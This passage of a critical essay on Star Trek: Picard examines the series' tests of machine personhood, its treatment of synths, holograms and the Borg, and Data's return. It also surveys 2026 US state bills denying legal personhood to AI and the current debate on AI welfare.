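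The tests give different results partly because they measure different things. Continuity of mind determines which person someone is, and mortality, if Data is right, is part of what makes a life worth having. Feeling and choice determine whether someone is a person at all, and Soji is the clearest case because she has both.

### Whose bodies count

Rosen thinks the season applies another, unacknowledged test. In her reading, it defends synthetic life but treats personhood as something visible in human anatomy, and it values synths as Data's descendants. Picard sets out to find Soji because she is in some sense Data's daughter, and she even tilts her head as Data did. The synths' would-be rescuers, by contrast, look like serpents and have no faces. Rosen argues that Soji turns them away partly because Picard appeals to her and partly because she sees nothing of herself in them.

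Soji had a better reason to reject the rescuers than their looks, since they were coming to exterminate organic life. But the show's makers chose to give them tentacles. The A500s complicate Rosen's account, because they had human faces and still got no rights. The Federation evidently required more than a human shape, perhaps flesh and blood or a family connection to somebody it had already accepted.

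Rosen also notices how often characters treat artificial bodies as inventory. In the fifth episode, as part of a rescue, Rios pretends to sell Seven of Nine, the former Borg drone from *Voyager*, to a dealer in Borg parts and shows the buyer a holographic map of her blood vessels and implants. Rosen groups the dealer with the scientists at Daystrom, who keep B-4 in pieces.

The Los Angeles Review of Books essay also argues that the difference between the xBs and the synths of Coppelius is mainly aesthetic, since both groups combine a mind with technology. The xBs have pale, mottled skin and live in grey, dark rooms, and the series shows them as damaged people whose implants have to come out. The synths are beautiful and live in sunshine, in a setting that resembles the Poussin painting the finale is named after. The essay grants that the Borg are horrifying because they take people's bodies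 and minds without consent, but adds that nobody asked Picard whether he wanted to become a synthetic.

The Borg took away Picard's will and used him against his own side, while Jurati and Soong gave a dead man his life back by moving his mind into an android body, the golem. Doctors similarly treat unconscious patients without asking them first. But Picard had been conscious until very recently, his friends knew he was dying, and the golem was ready for a mind before he died, so they could have asked him. They thought carefully about how long he would want to live in the new body, but apparently never considered whether he would want it. The finale passes over this with a joke about superpowers, but it is a serious omission given that Picard had flashbacks when he stepped onto a Borg ship.

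Damien Williams, who writes the blog A Future Worth Thinking About, had wanted a Star Trek series about machine personhood for years and liked much of this one, but he calls its treatment of holograms "ironically two-dimensional". Data wanted to be more human, whereas the holographic doctor on *Voyager* wanted control over his own program and acceptance as what he was. The doctor eventually told his captain that being a hologram was far superior to being flesh and blood. Williams argues that Star Trek accepts machine minds most readily when they try to emulate humans, and that holograms would have tested this bias. DeCandido is also exasperated that *Picard* treats synths and holograms as entirely different, although he allows that most holograms are not sentient.

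If feeling and choice are the tests of personhood, it shouldn't matter whether a mind has a biological body or a holographic one. The season gives no reason to think it does.

### Killer machines and the right to choose

Williams objects even more strongly to the Admonition. He accepts half of it, because people in stories do keep making new life, becoming afraid of it and trying to destroy it. He regards the other half, that the new life must therefore kill its makers, as the old nightmare of the killer machine. The season never refutes that half. Soji turns the rescuers away, the rescuers remain murderous, and the Federation accepts the synths of Coppelius as "Some Of The Good Ones". Williams calls this an ancient, gentle kind of bigotry, since it lets the galaxy go on fearing every other synthetic mind.

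Norgard offers the best defence. She compares the Admonition with the *Theogony*, Hesiod's poem about the Greek gods, in which each ruler fears his successors. Ouranos keeps his children from being born, and his son Kronos overthrows him. Kronos swallows his own children, and his son Zeus overthrows him. Each attempt to prevent a revolt causes it, and each generation teaches the next to expect another. In *Picard*, the Zhat Vash and the beings who left the Admonition both pass on a similar fear. Norgard argues that Picard breaks the cycle because he trusts Soji and leaves the decision to her. The Los Angeles Review of Books essay, though critical of much else, calls this the most peaceful resolution of an android story its author has seen.

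Picard did more than give way to Soji, though he arguably had no alternative. His friends had already tried force, with a grenade hidden in a football, and Soji caught it and threw it clear. Picard told her that his life was his gift to her, and flew out against the Romulans with no guarantee that she would change her mind. At first she didn't. She cried out when his ship was hit and stopped for a moment, then went back to work and opened the portal.

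The order of events also counts against Williams's argument. Riker's Starfleet fleet protected the synths when they were at their most dangerous, placing itself between the Romulans and the colony while the portal was open and before Soji had shown that she was one of the good ones. Williams is still right about everyone outside Coppelius, because the season ends without addressing what the Federation owes to a synthetic mind less appealing than Soji.

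### Present AI systems and the law

Today's AI systems talk as fluently as Data but have no humanlike body or lifespan. *Justice for Dr. Pulaski* (ADH, 2026) uses them to defend Katherine Pulaski, a doctor in *The Next Generation* who mispronounced Data's name and disputed his personhood. ADH used to be indignant on Data's behalf, but now thinks Pulaski had a point about systems whose language gives a false appearance of consciousness. Chatbots learned to talk from people who have feelings, which is a good reason to discount what they say about their own. But neither this nor the "gut-level revulsion" ADH describes shows that no machine could feel.

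Viewers could watch Soji's nightmares, but nobody can directly observe any feelings a language model might have, so the test of feeling gives no clear result for these models. According to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of a 2026 report on state legislation, some experts think the right computations would be enough for consciousness and that conscious AI may be near, while others think consciousness requires biology.

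Choice is a more promising test for AI agents that pursue goals. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) points out that such an agent might respond to legal rewards and penalties without being conscious, as corporations do. Mortality doesn't help, because a developer could give a chatbot a fixed lifespan with a timer, roughly what Jurati did for Picard, without making it any more of a person. Continuity of mind fails as a test because AI systems are easy to copy. AI Frontiers warns that if each copy could vote, one company could create an electorate.

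American law does not recognise any AI system as a person, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed statutes to prevent such recognition. By September 2026, legislators had introduced such bills in twelve states. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March. Its sponsor told reporters that AI should have no more rights than a hammer (quoted in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*), which is close to what Louvois first said about Data. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reported another bill in September. An Ohio bill would also declare AI systems non-sentient, but Trau (2026) expected no AI rules of any kind there in 2026 (*Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*).

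Research on AI welfare has not reached this certainty. Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, who study the question, think AI systems might be conscious or become so. The AI company Anthropic calls the moral status of its own model "deeply uncertain", as The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) notes. AI Frontiers doubts that today's language models should have legal personhood but opposes a permanent statutory ban. It expects such bans to change little at first, since AI systems have no rights to lose, and to matter mainly by stopping judges from recognising an AI as a person later. Under such a ban, Louvois, who first called Data a toaster, could not have ruled in his favour after the hearing changed her mind.

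## The Borg and Data in seasons two and three

When the Borg first appeared, in a 1989 episode of *The Next Generation*, nobody could bargain with them. According to SlashFilm, they set out to carve up Picard's ship and absorb its crew and technology. In the film *Star Trek: First Contact* (1996), Picard tells his officers to kill any colleague the Borg have assimilated, because the person they knew is gone.

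That scene upset Michael Chabon, who later ran the first season of *Picard*. In a Variety interview quoted by ComicBook.com, he calls Picard's claim "patently false", since the Borg had once assimilated Picard himself and he recovered. For the series, Chabon treated assimilation as a trauma, and he thought former drones deserved the same treatment as any other sentient creature. If he is right, the drones on a Borg ship are prisoners, and destroying the ship kills them.

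### The xBs

The first season applies this idea in the Borg Reclamation Project, on the derelict ship where Soji works. Hugh, a former drone from *The Next Generation*, directs the project. The staff try to help drones become individuals again, with mixed results. The patients chose the name xB for themselves, and Hugh tells Picard that a new name can be the first step to a new identity.

Hugh and Icheb, a young former drone whom Seven of Nine had rescued, both die during the season. Chabon defended both deaths in interviews collected by TrekCore. He described Icheb as a powerless victim, but said that Hugh's death had meaning because he died doing what he had done all his adult life, helping former Borg. The season then drops the story of the former Borg, or xBs, whom Hugh was helping. According to TrekToday's *Chabon Answers Fan Questions About Star Trek*, the crew filmed a scene in which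 surviving xBs begin to form a community with the synths of Coppelius, but the finale leaves it out.

### Jurati's collective

The Borg change in season two. Picard's crew travel to 2024 with a captive, the last Borg Queen of the Confederation's timeline. Agnes Jurati, the scientist who helped Picard in season one, gets closest to the Queen. Jurati murdered Maddox in that season under the influence of the Zhat Vash, and a court has since found her not criminally responsible. She now drinks alone and gets on better with machines than with people.

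Jurati merges with the Queen gradually. She links their minds to get information the crew needs, and later shoots the Queen to save a policeman. Because the crew cannot get home without the Queen, Jurati lets the dying Queen inject her with nanoprobes, the microscopic machines that carry out assimilation. She then hides from her friends that the Queen is in her head. Happiness strengthens the Queen's hold, and after Jurati sings at a party, the Queen takes over her body.

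By "Hide and Seek", the ninth episode, the Queen has turned a squad of mercenaries into drones and is seizing Picard's ship. Jurati's grief at the harm they are doing gives her back some control, and she starts to argue with the Queen. She says the Queen loses in every universe. She thinks the Queen conquers because she is lonely, and that conquest never satisfies her. She argues that people who chose to join would keep their individuality and fight for the collective willingly. The Queen protests that she would be collecting "scraps", according to StarTrek.com's *Recap*, but she gives in, and the two leave as one being.

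The merged Queen has lived another four hundred years when she meets Picard in 2401. She needs to link the shields of a Starfleet fleet to block an eruption that could kill billions. At the start of the season she had begun taking the ships by force, which led Picard to order his own ship to self-destruct. This time he recognises her and puts Seven in command, and Seven gives the Queen control. The Queen then requests provisional Federation membership for her people and offers to guard the transwarp conduit (a passage for very fast travel) that the eruption left.

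Voluntary membership answers the most obvious objection to the Borg, that they take people by force, but Jurati's own consent is doubtful. Jaime Babb, in *The Proper Pronoun for When One Shares One’s Body* (2022), notes that Jurati justifies each step towards the Queen with a flimsier excuse. Babb, a transgender woman, recognises this as the behaviour of someone edging towards a change she already wants, and reads the merger as self-actualisation. She admits that Jurati spends about 30 per cent of the season as a "meat puppet", but replies that in the end the two negotiate and each assimilates the other. This describes the ending well, but the Queen had already taken over Jurati's body when they negotiated.

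The new collective's first rescue is no better. After the Queen stabs Seven through the stomach, Jurati persuades her to heal Seven, and the treatment restores the Borg implants that Seven had lost when history changed. Nobody asks Seven first, and the emergency is a poor excuse because the Queen caused it.

A willing recruit would also need to be able to leave, and nobody asks Jurati whether members of her collective can. John Stuart Mill argued that nobody can validly sell himself into slavery, because the sale destroys the freedom that is supposed to justify it. A collective that makes its members happy to belong raises a similar problem, since their wish to stay may be a product of joining. In a review of "Hide and Seek", The Escapist's Darren Mooney recalls a rebel in *Deep Space Nine* who compared the Federation to the Borg because it also absorbs other peoples. Federation members can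 leave, however, as some threatened to do over the Romulan rescue.

No one asks who would hold rights under the arrangement, either. If the collective is a people, its members need rights against their Queen, such as privacy of thought and a say in what she does in their name. If it is a single mind, the Federation would be admitting one person with many bodies. Jurati's promise that members stay unique suggests a people, but no other member speaks. To check her claim, a careful Federation would want to interview a few of them while they are disconnected from the collective.

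Mooney mainly objects that Jurati's argument reduces an entire culture to one character's loneliness. The Spool finds the idea of a benevolent Borg lovely but unearned, because the heroes let a lifelong enemy fly off in an advanced starship after one conversation. It also points out that none of the heroes regrets what happens to the mercenaries. Seven beams the last mercenaries into the walls of a tunnel. By Chabon's standard these men were victims, and the crew treats them just as Picard told his officers to treat drones in *First Contact*.

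### Data and Lore in one body

Terry Matalas, the showrunner of season three, wanted to reunite the *Next Generation* crew and could not imagine doing so without Data. He told Collider that a character who had died twice could not come "magically back to life". He settled on a nearly human android that could look like Brent Spiner, who plays Data, at his present age. It would hold both Data and his malicious brother Lore, like Jekyll and Hyde.

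In the story, Altan Soong built this body and put into it what survived of Data, Lore, the earlier android B-4 and Data's daughter Lal, along with part of himself. He hoped the best of them would emerge, but he died before he could integrate them. When Data's friend Geordi La Forge switches the android on, several personalities speak in turn. Partitions separate them, but Lore still manages to take over a starship's computers and free the crew's enemies.

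In "Surrender", the eighth episode, La Forge's only hope is to remove the partition and trust that Data will win. When Lore starts stealing Data's memories, Data decides to give them to him, including his games of Sherlock Holmes, his poker nights, his brief affair with a crewmate and his cat, Spot. Once Lore has absorbed them all, he has in effect become Data. Keith DeCandido's *Consequences that Haven’t Happened Yet* (2023) describes the result as a new being with Data's compassion and some of Lore's snottiness. When La Forge asks how he feels, the new being pauses, then answers, "I feel." DeCandido finds the sequence self-indulgent but calls that answer, in many ways, the culmination of all Data's earlier appearances.

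Data's victory relies on the theory of identity that "we are our memories", as Spiner puts it in Britt's *21 Years Later, Brent Spiner Helped Reboot Data For Star Trek Canon*. But Lore had memories too, so on this theory the result could equally have been Lore with Data's memories added. The episode doesn't explain why Data prevails. The process also looks a lot like assimilation, since one mind absorbs another that then falls silent. Self-defence could justify absorbing Lore, but not B-4 and Lal, who had attacked nobody. No one asks what has become of them.

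Data's return also complicates the death he chose in season one. Chabon said in 2020 that Spiner had asked the writers not to "un-kill" Data. By 2023 Spiner, who admits he was dubious at first, was telling Britt that Data had never died, because he isn't human and his memories had survived like a hard drive from a wrecked computer. If Spiner is right, Picard never gave Data the death he asked for, because Soong had saved another copy. But if each copy is a separate person, Data did die, and his friends in season three are welcoming someone else. Trekking with Dennis' *Five Changes I'd Have Made To Star Trek* would have left Data dead.

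The best defence of Data's return in season three is that his new body ages. This gives him the finite life he had wanted, whereas Picard could only end his existence in season one.

### One signal for the whole fleet

The main plot of the season is a Borg attack on Starfleet. The Borg's allies are a rogue faction of Changelings, shape-shifters who fought the Federation in the Dominion War. StarTrek.com's *Recap* of "Võx", the ninth episode, explains most of the plan:

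1. When the Borg assimilated Picard 35 years earlier, they wrote new genetic code into his body. Doctors later mistook its effects for a brain disease.
2. Picard passed the code on to his son, Jack Crusher. Picard could only receive the Borg's signals, but Jack can transmit them and control other people.
3. The Changelings stole Picard's original body, which Starfleet had kept after his mind moved to the golem, and removed the altered tissue.
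4. Disguised as officers, they added the altered DNA to the software of Starfleet's transporters, which take people apart and reassemble them elsewhere. The software now treats the DNA as common to every species and puts it into everyone who uses a transporter.
5. The code does not spread in humans over 25, so it affects only the younger crew.
6. Starfleet gathers its ships for an anniversary and turns on Fleet Formation, a system that makes them operate as one. Jack, now under the Queen's control, sends the signal. The young officers turn on their seniors, and the Borg have the fleet.

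One crew retakes its bridge, but the linked fleet moves the ship by remote control and destroys it. Picard and his old friends escape to the *Enterprise-D*, their ship from *The Next Generation*. La Forge has restored it, and it is too old to be on the network. In the finale, Picard connects himself to the collective to bring Jack out. The *Enterprise-D* then destroys the Queen's ship, and the young officers recover.

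In season one, people fear androids as a separate kind of being that might turn on them. In season three, the victims are human officers who lose control of their own bodies. None of the rights that Picard once claimed for Data would have helped them. Nobody seems afraid of androids any more, and the crew plug Data into the ship's systems even after Lore's sabotage.

The attacks in the two seasons are more alike than the characters notice. In both, outsiders turned Starfleet's own equipment against it. Yet sixteen years after the Mars attack, Starfleet linked all its ships, and Picard is amazed that an admiral would endorse something so Borg-like.

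Jack's story also makes Jurati's faith in consent harder to share. He is lonely, as she was, and once half believed that people who could act with one mind would end war and bigotry. He goes to the Queen intending to kill her, finds he cannot, and then lets her assimilate him, which is a kind of consent but hardly a free one.

### What the last season forgot

Season three made the Borg villains again, as Gizmodo Australia had warned it easily could after "Hide and Seek". Looper's *The Ending Of Star Trek* points out that the new Queen no longer wants to assimilate people, only to annihilate them. Jurati's collective never appears, as Gizmodo's *What’s the Deal With Borg-Jurati?* notes. In "Võx" the characters are shocked because nobody has seen the Borg for over a decade, although Picard had met Jurati's Borg only the year before. Trekking with Dennis complains that the series ignores its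 earlier chapters.

StarTrek.com's *Recap* of the season two finale describes Jurati's people as separate from the original Borg, so the old Queen's return is not strictly a contradiction. But Starfleet had an ally who knew the Borg from the inside, and nobody thinks of calling her. Chabon's idea survives only in Picard's order to his officers to set their weapons to stun against the young crew. Even then, he is protecting colleagues, and the old Queen's drones are already dead when he finds them, so he never has to decide whether to spare a stranger.

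The Federalist instead criticizes the series for embracing transhumanism, by which it means the idea that a person is a pattern of data and the body only a vehicle. It cites Picard's transfer to an android body, Data's unexplained leap into "true, empathetic personhood" and a Borg plot that treats DNA like computer code. (It also wrongly says Picard died fighting the shape-shifters, who don't appear until season three.) The first example is fair, and Spiner's hard-drive comparison supports it. The third is weak, because rewriting people like software is the villains' plan and the heroes undo it. The body also matters more in season three than the review acknowledges. The Borg needed Picard's original body even though his mind had moved to a new one, and what Jack inherits from his father is biological. On Data, the review asserts without argument that machines will never be conscious.

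The synths get less attention than the Borg. Soji appears briefly at the start of season two, and Isa Briones, who plays her, then plays Kore, the daughter of a geneticist in 2024. Kore discovers that her father made her and that she is apparently the only survivor of many clones. Her story resembles Soji's but has no connection with synth rights. Soji is absent from season three.

Yet season three contains the series' best test of the repeal. After the ban ended, according to StarTrek.com's *Recap* of "The Bounty", Starfleet apparently took over Soong's unfinished android and kept it in a vault of secret weapons, where it served as the inventory. When Riker breaks in, the security system plays notes from a tune that Data once failed to whistle, and the vault opens when Riker finishes it. A court had ruled that Starfleet did not own Data, but Starfleet had been using a mind that contained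 him as equipment. Riker had argued against Data at that hearing and now rescues him, but no one, including Riker, objects that Starfleet had no right to keep him there.
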